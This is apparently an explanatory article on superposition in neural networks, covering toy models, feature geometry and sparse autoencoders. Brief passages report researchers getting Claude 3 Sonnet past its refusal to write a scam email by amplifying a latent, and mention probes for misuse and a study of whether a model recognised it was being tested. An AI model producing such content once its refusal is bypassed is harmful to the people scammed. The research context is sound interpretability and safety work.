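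The trained networks and the calculation gave similar maps, with three regions. In one, the network does not represent the second feature. In another, the single dimension represents only the second feature, and in the third, at low densities, it represents both. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls such a map a phase diagram, by analogy with a chart of the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. The best weights change abruptly where the loss of one arrangement drops below that of another. A second map, for three features in two dimensions, also had distinct regions.

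Some of the boundaries are less sharp than the analogy suggests. McGrath found that the best weights can shift gradually from one arrangement towards another as the density changes, which explains a blurry patch in the first map. But the switch between the opposed pair and the shared direction appears sudden. At some settings he also found two separate minima, so training can settle in the worse one.

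A larger experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last counted about a thousandth as much as the first. The linear model always stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions, and so did the ReLU network when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, the ReLU network began to store additional ones in opposed pairs. The less important features shared dimensions first, while the most important still had dimensions of their own. When the features were rarest, all of them were in superposition, and many biases were negative, as one would expect if they were filtering out interference. The pattern was much the same with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

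Interference also made the networks easier to attack. When features overlap, an attacker can distort the network's output for an important feature by slightly changing many others. Elhage and colleagues tested this with changes no larger than a tenth the size of the average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

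Several researchers repeated the main experiments, some working from a draft and using their own code. Kshitij Sachan and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the basic results, the phase diagrams and one of the main geometric results. McGrath reproduced the basic results and the phase diagrams. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots "with very little fuss", and Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn each replicated parts of the paper. The results are therefore very unlikely to come from a bug or a lucky run, but because everyone used the same kind of artificial data, the replications don't show whether real networks deal with similar data.

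Mathematicians have proved only some of what the experiments show. They have proved that superposition never lowers the loss in the linear model, and McGrath solved the smallest ReLU case exactly. For large numbers of features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved only that a model can recover which features are on, whereas the 2022 model minimises the squared error. Their proof shows that suitable weights and biases exist, but not that training will find them.

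### Pentagons and tetrahedra

If all features are equally important and equally common, there is no basis for giving one a dimension over another. Elhage and colleagues studied this case with 400 features and 30 dimensions. Stored features have directions of length about 1 and ignored features have directions of length about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per stored feature.

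This ratio stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of densities, though one might expect it to fall smoothly as features become rarer and the network stores more of them. In that range the features formed opposed pairs, as in the two-feature example, with each pair perpendicular to the others.

To look at features one at a time, the authors defined the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j(Ŵ_i · W_j)²

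where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. If W_i has length 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1/1 = 1, and each member of an opposed pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

For a pentagon, five directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 72° apart. Each is 72° from two of the others and 144° from the other two. The squared cosines of these angles are about 0.095 and 0.655, so the denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, and D = 1/2.5 = 2/5. Dividing two dimensions equally among five features should also give 2/5 of a dimension per feature.

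The dimensionalities of the trained features clustered at a few such fractions. Besides 1/2 and 2/5, these included 2/3 (three features forming a triangle in a plane), 3/4 (four forming a tetrahedron in three dimensions) and 3/8 (eight in three dimensions, forming a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45°). Larger arrangements broke up into smaller ones in perpendicular subspaces. Five features in three dimensions, for example, formed a triangle and an opposed pair, so three had a dimensionality of 2/3 and two had 1/2. Features in different groups do not interfere with each other, which limits how many false signals can add up.

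The loss explains why such shapes appear. If every stored direction has length 1 and there is no bias, only the interference term can vary, so training has to spread the directions over a sphere with as little overlap as possible. This resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere, and several of the shapes are known solutions to it. The pentagon also works well with the ReLU. Features 144° apart interfere negatively, and the ReLU removes this interference when only one of them is active. A negative bias reduces the positive interference between neighbours.

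The shapes distort when the features are not identical. *Toy Models of Superposition* varied the density of one feature in a network with five features in two dimensions, starting from a density of 5% for all of them. The others moved away from it as it became more common and closer as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and placed the other four in two opposed pairs. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so finding the better one required training each network several times and keeping the best result.

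The features' dimensionalities also jumped from one fraction to another during training. In one network whose features all ended up in opposed pairs, some features suddenly swapped dimensionalities, and the loss dropped each time. "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that the smooth loss curves of larger networks may consist of many such small jumps.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly a peculiarity of their model. They thought superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons were much more likely to generalise to real networks than the shapes or the jumps. In a later comment, two of them reported that the shapes are often cleaner when more features compete for space and when training lasts longer.

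### Capacity and the choice of activation function

Redwood's own study, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), gives a more general account of when features share dimensions. It uses the same quantity as the dimensionality above but calls it capacity. Each feature has a capacity between 0 and 1, and the capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions, so training resembles dividing a fixed budget among the features. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if the reduction would still be larger than this as its capacity reaches 1, and it gets no capacity if the reduction would be smaller even at 0.

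This explains why so many features end up with a capacity of exactly 0 or 1. It also shows that superposition requires diminishing returns: spreading capacity over several features makes sense when each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the one before. If each increase helps more, it is best to give some features a full dimension and the rest nothing, so no superposition occurs.

Scherlis and colleagues exactly solve a model whose units square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The model computes a weighted sum of the squares of the features, whereas the 2022 model reconstructs the features themselves. Features share a dimension only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much a quantity consists of rare, large values, is above 3. If a feature is present with probability p, and is +1 or −1 when present and 0 otherwise, its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing becomes possible when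 p is below a third.

If λ is the importance above which a feature gets a full dimension, and k is the kurtosis, features share dimensions when their importance is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ. The lower limit is 22% of λ at a density of 10%. At 1% it falls to 2% of λ, so a much wider range of features can share. For six features and three neurons, theory and trained networks gave a phase diagram with the same three outcomes as the 2022 model, though the details differed.

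Both the boundaries between these outcomes and the geometry of the features depend on the activation function. Sachan reported in his comment on the 2022 paper that the phase diagrams vary considerably between functions, and that some functions seem to produce more polysemanticity than others. In the squaring model, the features form one large group in which many of them can interfere, rather than the small, separate shapes of the ReLU model. The basic trade-off therefore seems to be general, while pentagons and tetrahedra depend on the architecture, as "Toy Models of Superposition" had suggested they might.

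The model's results also depend on its size. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the 2022 model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups although nothing in the data distinguished them. The model stored one group with directions of substantial length, while the lengths of the others shrank almost to zero. In wider layers, the stored group was larger, and it eventually included every feature. The model always stored more features than the layer had dimensions, so superposition occurred at every width.

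Leaving a feature out adds the same loss at any width, while storing it adds less loss as the layer widens and overlaps shrink. Guo and colleagues calculate that the width at which every feature becomes worth storing grows in proportion to E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. This has the same form as the compressed-sensing formula. Well beyond that width, doubling the number of dimensions roughly halves the loss. They derive these results by treating interference as random noise from many small overlaps, without assuming any particular shape, and the predictions fit the trained networks well.

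### From directions to neurons

The model described so far cannot have polysemantic neurons because its middle layer, like a word embedding, has no privileged basis. To see how superposition affects neurons, Elhage and colleagues gave that layer a privileged basis by adding a ReLU, so that h = ReLU(Wx).

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes networks trained with ten features and five neurons, in which each feature was 0.75 times as important as the one before. The experiment varied how often features occurred. Because these small networks were hard to train, 1,000 were trained at each frequency and the one with the lowest loss was kept. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, but neurons represented several when features were rare. At intermediate frequencies, the same network contained neurons of both kinds.

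The toy model suggests why some neurons respond to one feature and others to several. In the model, the density of the features determines which kind of neuron appears, even when the network and training method stay the same. The same process could therefore produce both a curve detector and a neuron that responds to cats and cars, if the features differ in density and importance.

*Toy Models of Superposition* points out a weakness in this experiment. The task does not require the ReLU in the middle layer, so training bypasses it where possible. If the neurons have biases, for example, training makes the biases large and positive so that the ReLU never sets a value to zero. The paper therefore turns to computing absolute values, which does require the ReLU, and again finds neurons that each represent a single common feature and polysemantic neurons for rare features.

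Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported in another comment that they could remove polysemantic neurons from toy models by giving the network enough neurons and changing how they initialised and trained it. They found cases in which this may not reduce performance.

### When features occur together

Real features are rarely independent. Fur, ears and eyes tend to occur in the same photographs, while other features almost never occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of such correlations in a few experiments, mostly with networks small enough to draw. When two features were always present or absent together, the network stored them in perpendicular directions if there was room, because they would otherwise interfere every time they occurred. With less room, it stored them in adjacent directions, and with even less, it stored only their sum. Features that never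 occurred together ended up in opposite directions, where they could share a dimension without any loss of accuracy.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also describes a network trained to represent 20 features in ten dimensions. The features formed two sets of ten, and those within a set always occurred together. Features in the same set were almost perpendicular, with little superposition, and the overlaps were between the two sets. In a real network with this structure, one could analyse a narrow range of inputs as if there were no superposition. According to the paper, this would not be enough for claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for all inputs.

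In these experiments, interference was still mostly something to avoid. Prieto and colleagues show that when many features vary together, interference can supply much of a feature's readout. A feature's readout is the sum of its own signal, which is its value times ‖W_i‖², and the contributions of the other features. Suppose 12 features are so closely related that two dimensions can reproduce them exactly, and each plays the same role. A linear network then gives each feature's direction a squared length of 2/12, so a feature's own signal supplies only a sixth of the variation in its readout. The other 11 features supply the remaining five sixths, through what the standard account would call interference.

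Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 12 features correlated in a cycle, like the months, with neighbouring features more strongly correlated. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does, and the interference between them was helpful. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposed pairs and filtered out the interference. With 12, it stored each feature separately, so there was no interference. Prieto and colleagues say the 2022 experiments missed helpful interference because the correlated pairs they used left too much independent variation for a linear method to compress without merging features.

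They then replaced the invented statistics with real ones from Wikipedia text. They trained the 2022 network to reconstruct about 1.6 million lists, each recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings, such as sports terms or first names, formed clusters. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker unless training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the 12 months formed a circle, with words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they tend to appear with.

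Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favours arrangements that use correlations. To store features separately and filter out interference, the network needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. An arrangement that uses correlations needs a total of only about m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200.

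These results narrow the scope of the original account. A network still stores more features than it has dimensions, and the ReLU still removes some false signals, but the layout also reflects which features occur together. Researchers had found clusters and circles of this kind in language models, where the 2022 model would lead them to expect directions spread as far apart as possible. The experiments show that correlations are enough to produce such layouts, though language models could still have them for other reasons.

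### Assumptions built into the data

Independence was the easiest assumption to relax, because it only required different data. Sparsity is harder to check. The toy model shows what happens at a given density, but nobody knew how dense or important the features in a real network were, and Elhage and colleagues listed estimating this as an open question. They had reason to think that some features are very sparse, because language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence. These include some of the paper's authors, whose names presumably account for far fewer than one in a million words.

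The task is also artificial, because the loss directly penalises the network for every feature it fails to reconstruct, in proportion to an importance the experimenters chose. A language model is trained to predict text, so storing a feature helps only if a later layer uses it. The importances are meant to stand in for this usefulness, but they leave out how later layers would use the features and how much interference those layers could tolerate.

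Each feature is also a single number with a single direction. Experimenters would have to represent a continuous, cyclic property, such as the orientation of an edge, as several separate features and decide how many to use.

All the measurements in the toy model rely on knowing the features in advance. The experimenters generated x and could read each feature's direction from a column of W. Someone studying a layer of a trained language model has only the activation vectors h and must infer both the features and their directions from them.

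## From the concept to dictionary learning

If a network uses superposition, a list of its neurons is not a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features for safety reasons. With one, a researcher could hope to show that no feature connected with deception takes part in a given computation, which is a stronger result than searching for such a feature and not finding it. The group called any method that produces such a list a solution to superposition. By the end of 2023, many researchers had settled on dictionary learning as their candidate.

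### The argument and its premises

The case for dictionary learning rests on four premises.

1. A network represents features as directions in activation space, and their contributions add.
2. A layer represents more features than it has dimensions.
3. Only a few features are active on any one input.
4. If every activation vector is a sum of a few unknown directions, a sparse factorisation of many such vectors recovers the directions.

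To factorise the activations, one stacks them into a table H with one row per input and looks for two smaller or sparser tables, A and B, whose product is close to H. The rows of B are the directions. Each row of A gives how active every direction is on one input, and most of its entries must be zero. If the premises hold, one finds the features of a real model by collecting its activations and factorising them in this way.

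The toy model supports only the second of these premises, by showing that ordinary training produces superposition when sparse features outnumber dimensions. The experiment was built on the first and third, because the network could store a feature only as a direction and the experimenters chose how rare the features were. It was still a guess that a language model's features are sparse and outnumber its dimensions.

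The toy model did not test the fourth premise, since the experimenters could read the directions from the weights. Compressed sensing doesn't justify the premise either, because it recovers feature values when the directions are known, while dictionary learning has to find both the values and the directions. A good factorisation also doesn't have to reflect anything the network has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for trained networks and for networks with random weights.

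An experiment soon challenged the first premise. Researchers had trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A small non-linear network could recover the board state from the transformer's activations, but a linear probe could not, which suggested that the model did not store the board as directions. Chris Olah, who had worked on the toy model, replied that the transformer might still store the board as directions, but with a different set of features.

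In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Neel Nanda describes finding them. The transformer plays both colours, and it represents each square as holding "my" piece or the opponent's, whereas the probe had looked for black or white. A linear probe can read these features, and editing the activations along the probe's directions makes the model play moves that are legal on the edited board. This confirmed a risky prediction of the linear hypothesis, though only for one small model.

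### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find the directions in an ordinary model after training, or change the model slightly to make the directions easier to find.

In the toy model, adding an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations, easily removes superposition but raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected a large increase in a real model, because superposition may let a network perform like one with several times as many neurons. They thought that adding neurons might make up for this. The practical limit on a model is computation, and a model could have many more neurons for the same amount of computation if most of them stayed switched off. Mixture-of-experts models do something similar by running only a few blocks of neurons on each input.

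A simple argument supports the mixed approach. If training has found the amount of superposition with the lowest loss, the loss is flat at that point, so a model with slightly less superposition should perform almost as well.

Finding the directions afterwards leaves the model's performance untouched. Elhage and colleagues described it as a fairly standard problem in sparse coding, another name for dictionary learning, but they listed four difficulties:

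- Nobody knows how many directions to look for. In a model without superposition, one could count the neurons.
- The directions are not parts of the network. They are "virtual neurons", so a description that uses them is a step further away from what the weights do.
- The problem is enormous. For a large language model, the table of activations might have millions of columns (neurons) and billions of rows (tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes). Its factorisation might have to be a thousand times larger.
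- Interference no longer helps. When one trains a model to avoid superposition, interference raises the loss and so pushes training the right way. After training, the amount of superposition is fixed.

### Why researchers stopped trying to remove superposition

*Softmax Linear Units*, an earlier paper from the toy model group, changed the architecture but could not clearly reduce superposition without making the models perform worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the difficulty of training a state-of-the-art model under such constraints, and adds that attempts to build in sparsity have not always made models more interpretable.

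*Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), gave a more basic reason. Neurons remained polysemantic even in models that ruled out superposition by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This happens because training penalizes each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and one neuron available to represent two equally common contexts, each always followed by its own word. If the neuron responds to only one context, the model predicts that word perfectly but guesses among all 10,000 words in the other context, so its average penalty is about 4.6. If the neuron responds to both contexts, the model gives each of the two words a probability of one half, and the penalty is 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed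 neuron, even though the layer can then no longer distinguish the two contexts. This is the same kind of solution as W = (1, 1) in the toy model.

Dictionary learning was also practical, because anyone with access to a model's activations could try it. Cunningham and colleagues trained each of their dictionaries in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Researchers have still continued to work on models that are interpretable by design. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers training methods that make features, weights or attention sparse.

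### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, approximates dictionary learning with a small neural network. The version that Cunningham and colleagues used processes an activation vector h in two steps.

1. It computes c = ReLU(Mh + b). Each entry of c is the activation of one latent, and each row of the matrix M is that latent's direction.
2. It computes ĥ = Mᵀc, which is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the activation of its latent.

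Training adjusts M and b to reduce the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ c_i

The first term measures how far the reconstruction ĥ is from h. The second is an L1 penalty, which favours reconstructions that use little total activation, and α sets its weight. Every direction has length 1, because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. If the layer has m dimensions, the SAE has R × m latents, where the experimenter chooses R. A dictionary with R above 1 is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the space has dimensions.

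The first step is the same calculation as the toy model's readout, with M in place of Wᵀ. Later SAEs usually use separate matrices for the two steps.

A small example is a layer with two dimensions and three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each 120° from the others. One SAE has these three directions as its dictionary. Another has the two axes and their opposites, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In this example α is 0.1, and every latent has a bias of −0.05, which is the best value here for both SAEs. A single feature with the value 0.8 gives the following results.

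| Active feature | h | Latents with the true directions | Loss | Latents with the axes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0) | one at 0.75 | 0.078 | one at 0.75 | 0.078 |
| 2 | (−0.4, 0.69) | one at 0.75 | 0.078 | two, at 0.35 and 0.64 | 0.104 |
| 3 | (−0.4, −0.69) | one at 0.75 | 0.078 | two, at 0.35 and 0.64 | 0.104 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct h well, but the axes need two latents for each of features 2 and 3, which increases the penalty. The loss is therefore lower for the true directions, although the SAE is not given them in advance. Only experiments can show whether training finds them.

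The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. The latent's value is 0.75 when the feature's value is 0.8, because the penalty rewards lower activations. Researchers call this shrinkage. And if features 1 and 2 are both active at 0.8, their directions partly cancel, and the SAE gives both latents only 0.35. A search for the best values of c on this input would give 0.7 for both. An SAE computes c with only one matrix multiplication and one ReLU, so it is faster than such a search but less accurate.

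### From toy data to production models

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested the fourth premise in December 2022, in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They invented a set of directions, generated artificial activations as sparse sums of them, and trained SAEs on these activations. They scored each SAE by finding the latent closest to each true direction and averaging the cosine similarities, as they explain in their early 2023 slides, *Minor sparse coding update*. The SAEs recovered directions almost identical to the true ones. They wrote that this was contrary to some initial expectations, given how simple the method is.

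They also looked for ways to estimate the number of features when it is unknown. In the toy data, they could do this from how many latents never became active, the losses of SAEs of different sizes, and whether those SAEs learned similar directions.

The results on activations from a small language model were inconclusive. In their comment on the 2022 paper, Sharkey and colleagues suggest that their SAEs may have been too small or undertrained. When they tried again in early 2023 with a tiny language model, the results looked much more like those from the toy data. These experiments showed that an SAE can find the directions when the data fit the first three premises, but they couldn't show that a real model's activations fit those premises.

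With real models there are no known features to compare the latents with, so researchers judged latents mainly by whether people or language models could interpret them. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mostly with the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. It has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. To score a latent, they showed GPT-4 five passages on which the latent was strongly active and asked it to explain the activity. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activity on ten other passages, half of them chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

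In the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions. In the early layers, the latents scored well above random directions, the axes of the residual stream, and the directions found by principal component analysis and a related method, independent component analysis. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared in the last. Scores also varied a lot between latents. The first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so the explanation for at least one of them was useless.

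Some of their evidence did not depend on explanations. One latent was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing its contribution mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that often follows. They also studied sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the next word should be the recipient's name. They could push the model's prediction towards a different name by changing a few latents, and this took fewer changes than with principal components.

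The SAE's reconstructions lost a good deal of information. The model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40 when Cunningham and colleagues substituted them for one layer's activations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. They also found that dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, so high interpretability scores are weak evidence that a layer has more features than dimensions.

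*Towards Monosemanticity* appeared the following month and studied neurons in the strict sense. Its model was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on eight billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 latents. A member of the team scored samples of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, and the latents scored far higher. Explanations written by a language model also predicted the activity of latents better than that of neurons.

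In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model by applying it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained SAEs with about one million, four million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

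To check four latents with simple interpretations, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well each description fitted the text that activated the latent, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). One of these latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE's training data contained no pictures. They used automated scoring to compare a larger, random sample of latents with neurons.

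Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's behavior. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone for money, but it wrote the email when they held a latent for scam emails at ten times its highest normal activation. This is good evidence that the latent can influence the output, but an activation that large never occurs in ordinary use.

The largest dictionary had only about 12 million working latents, because roughly 65% of its latents were not active on any of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues thought they might still be orders of magnitude short of all the features. With current methods, finding the rest would take more computation than training the model did. The size of the problem, one of the difficulties on the 2022 list, proved as serious as Elhage and colleagues had feared.

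Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dealt with shrinkage and inactive latents. They dropped the L1 penalty and kept only the k most active latents on each input, setting the rest to zero. Their largest SAE, trained on activations from GPT-4, had 16 million latents, of which only about 7% were inactive. Besides measuring how well short explanations matched the latents, they added tests of whether the dictionary contained latents for properties they expected to find and whether each latent affected only a few of the model's outputs. When GPT-4 ran on the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

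Nobody has a direct measure of how good a dictionary is. Templeton and colleagues concede that SAE training optimises a mixture of reconstruction accuracy and sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, and that they don't know how to weight the two. Larger dictionaries also split latents into finer ones, and repeated training runs can give different dictionaries. Both findings raise the question of what counts as a feature.

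### Did the toy model cause the turn to dictionary learning?

Templeton and colleagues write that the toy model, combined with the difficulty of understanding polysemantic language models, "triggered efforts to apply dictionary learning". Several of them had worked on the toy model, so they are not neutral, but the researchers who made the first efforts agree. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge write in their comment that the 2022 paper "inspired" their work, which set out to address the difficulties it had listed. Cunningham and colleagues cite the work of Sharkey and colleagues as their motivation. The toy model also set the research agenda at Anthropic, the company that produced it, which described its interpretability research as focused on resolving "the challenge of superposition".

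The method is much older. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding in the 1990s to model how the visual cortex represents images, and Barez and colleagues describe SAEs as built directly on decades of such work. Researchers had also applied it to language, as in Faruqui and colleagues' *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015). Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed that the embedding of a word with several senses, such as "tie", is a superposition of vectors for the separate senses. They used sparse coding to break 300-dimensional embeddings down into about 2,000 "atoms of discourse". In 2021 Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to transformers. Their title describes a word's representation in context as "a linear superposition of transformer factors".

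So the idea, the method and even the word were available before 2022. Elhage and colleagues seem to have known little of this work. The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* calls the search for directions a sparse coding problem but cites nobody who had tried sparse coding on a neural network. Its discussion of related work has no section on sparse coding, does not mention Arora, and traces the superposition hypothesis to the puzzle of polysemantic neurons.

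In the later web version, Elhage and colleagues add a section on sparse coding and dictionary learning and call Arora's work the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial networks. They thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related work they had "originally missed". Bricken later replicated the toy experiment by Sharkey and colleagues and led *Towards Monosemanticity*.

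The two versions suggest that the toy model did not grow out of earlier dictionary learning, and that people who studied neurons had largely overlooked that literature. The 2022 paper gave them a reason to expect more features than dimensions, and a list of obstacles to work on. "Triggered" is therefore a fair word for what happened in mechanistic interpretability. But Yun and colleagues had already applied the method to language models, so superposition was not fruitful in the strict sense of leading to methods that nobody would have tried without it. It was fruitful in the weaker sense that it turned scattered experiments into a research programme.

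### How useful the dictionaries have been

By 2025 researchers were asking whether SAEs did anything better than simpler methods. An early comparison by Templeton and colleagues had favoured SAEs. They took the positive and negative examples they had used to identify a latent and subtracted the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and in most cases could not use them to steer the model as intended, but they noted that they had used very few examples.

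With more examples, the simpler methods usually did better. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways to detect a concept in the activations of two of Google's Gemma models and to steer the models' output towards that concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. Subtracting averages was among the best ways to detect a concept. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

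Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions where SAEs should help a probe, such as scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data. Across 113 datasets, SAE latents sometimes gave better results than other methods, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly. A probe restricted to a few SAE latents worked on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half of the gap. The team then deprioritized basic research on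 SAEs, though it kept them as one tool among others.

These results count against the idea that latents are the model's own features and that harmful intent is one of them, because a few latents should then be enough. But they don't show which part of the idea is wrong. The dictionary may be missing the relevant latent, the reconstruction may lose the information, or the model may represent harmful intent with many features together. Othello allows a cleaner test because researchers already knew a set of features there that a linear probe can read. In a 2024 report that Templeton and colleagues cite, Robert Aizi found only nine of 180 such board features among an SAE's latents.

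Defenders of SAEs made two main replies. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, argue that the latents that respond to a concept often differ from those that make the model produce it. When they selected latents by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and nearly matched methods that use labelled examples.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give the other reply in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The unfavourable comparisons all begin with a concept the researcher has already chosen and can illustrate with examples, whereas an SAE needs neither a chosen concept nor examples of it. The first Othello probes failed because the researchers looked for black and white pieces, and a method that does not start from such a guess could in principle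 avoid the mistake. This defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that latents are the best way to work with concepts people already understand.

The large laboratories' published accounts of their own practice mostly fit this division of labour. They use probes for monitoring. In January 2026 Google DeepMind described probes it had developed to detect misuse of its Gemini models in production, and Anthropic described a defence against attempts to extract dangerous information that includes linear probes. The laboratories use SAEs mainly for exploration. In 2025 OpenAI used them to find out why models trained on narrowly bad advice begin to misbehave more widely, and Anthropic used them to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. None of these uses requires a complete list of features, which is what Elhage and colleagues had wanted from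 a solution to superposition.

Google DeepMind has also continued to supply dictionaries to others, releasing Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. The collection includes both SAEs and transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a sparse hidden layer, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore describes a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes a single set of activations.

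## Whether superposition in trained language models can be tested

Dictionary learning assumes that the layers of real language models represent more features than they have dimensions. The toy model could not establish this, because the experimenters had invented its features and knew how many there were. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers have since collected evidence from real models, but its strength depends on what counts as a feature.

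### When the claim is trivially true

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for cats and one for cars. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then cat + car and cat − car are features too, although Elhage and colleagues remark that they look more like mixtures. A linear readout recovers all four features exactly from the two neurons, so the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The same is true of every other layer that represents anything, so no experiment could count against the claim in this form.

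Superposition can be tested empirically if researchers choose the features before they look at the network. For a layer with m dimensions, they list more than m properties of the input and check how many a decoder can recover. If it recovers m or fewer, the claim of superposition is false for that list. The properties have to vary fairly independently, because otherwise one could pad the list with mixtures like cat + car. The test is better at establishing superposition than at ruling it out, because a negative result applies only to the list tested. The first attempt to probe the Othello model failed with black and white pieces as the features, but a later attempt with a different list succeeded.

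One can also define features as the directions that describe the activations most sparsely. Superposition is then the claim that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a set of more than m. This claim would be false if the activations were no easier to describe in this way than random noise with the same mean and spread. Sparse autoencoders test roughly this version. A positive result would not show where the sparse structure came from, since the text or the architecture could produce it without any learning.

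Elhage and colleagues had another version in mind, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. If ever larger networks stopped adding new properties of this kind before their number reached the width of the layer in question, that would count against superposition, but nobody knows how large a network is sufficient.

### Counting what a model knows

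An informal argument for superposition is that language models can recall facts about more people than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues supply its main premise, that models can do this for people who rarely appear in the training text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and reported about 12,000 neurons in the smallest and 524,000 in the largest, counting all layers. Wikipedia alone has more than a million biographies, so a large model could plausibly recall facts about more people than it has neurons.

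The weak step in the argument is inferring that a model has a feature for a person because it stores facts about them. A model stores these facts in its weights, and the largest of the seven models has 6.9 billion weights, but superposition concerns activations. A layer could also identify people by combinations of attributes. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with separate features for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

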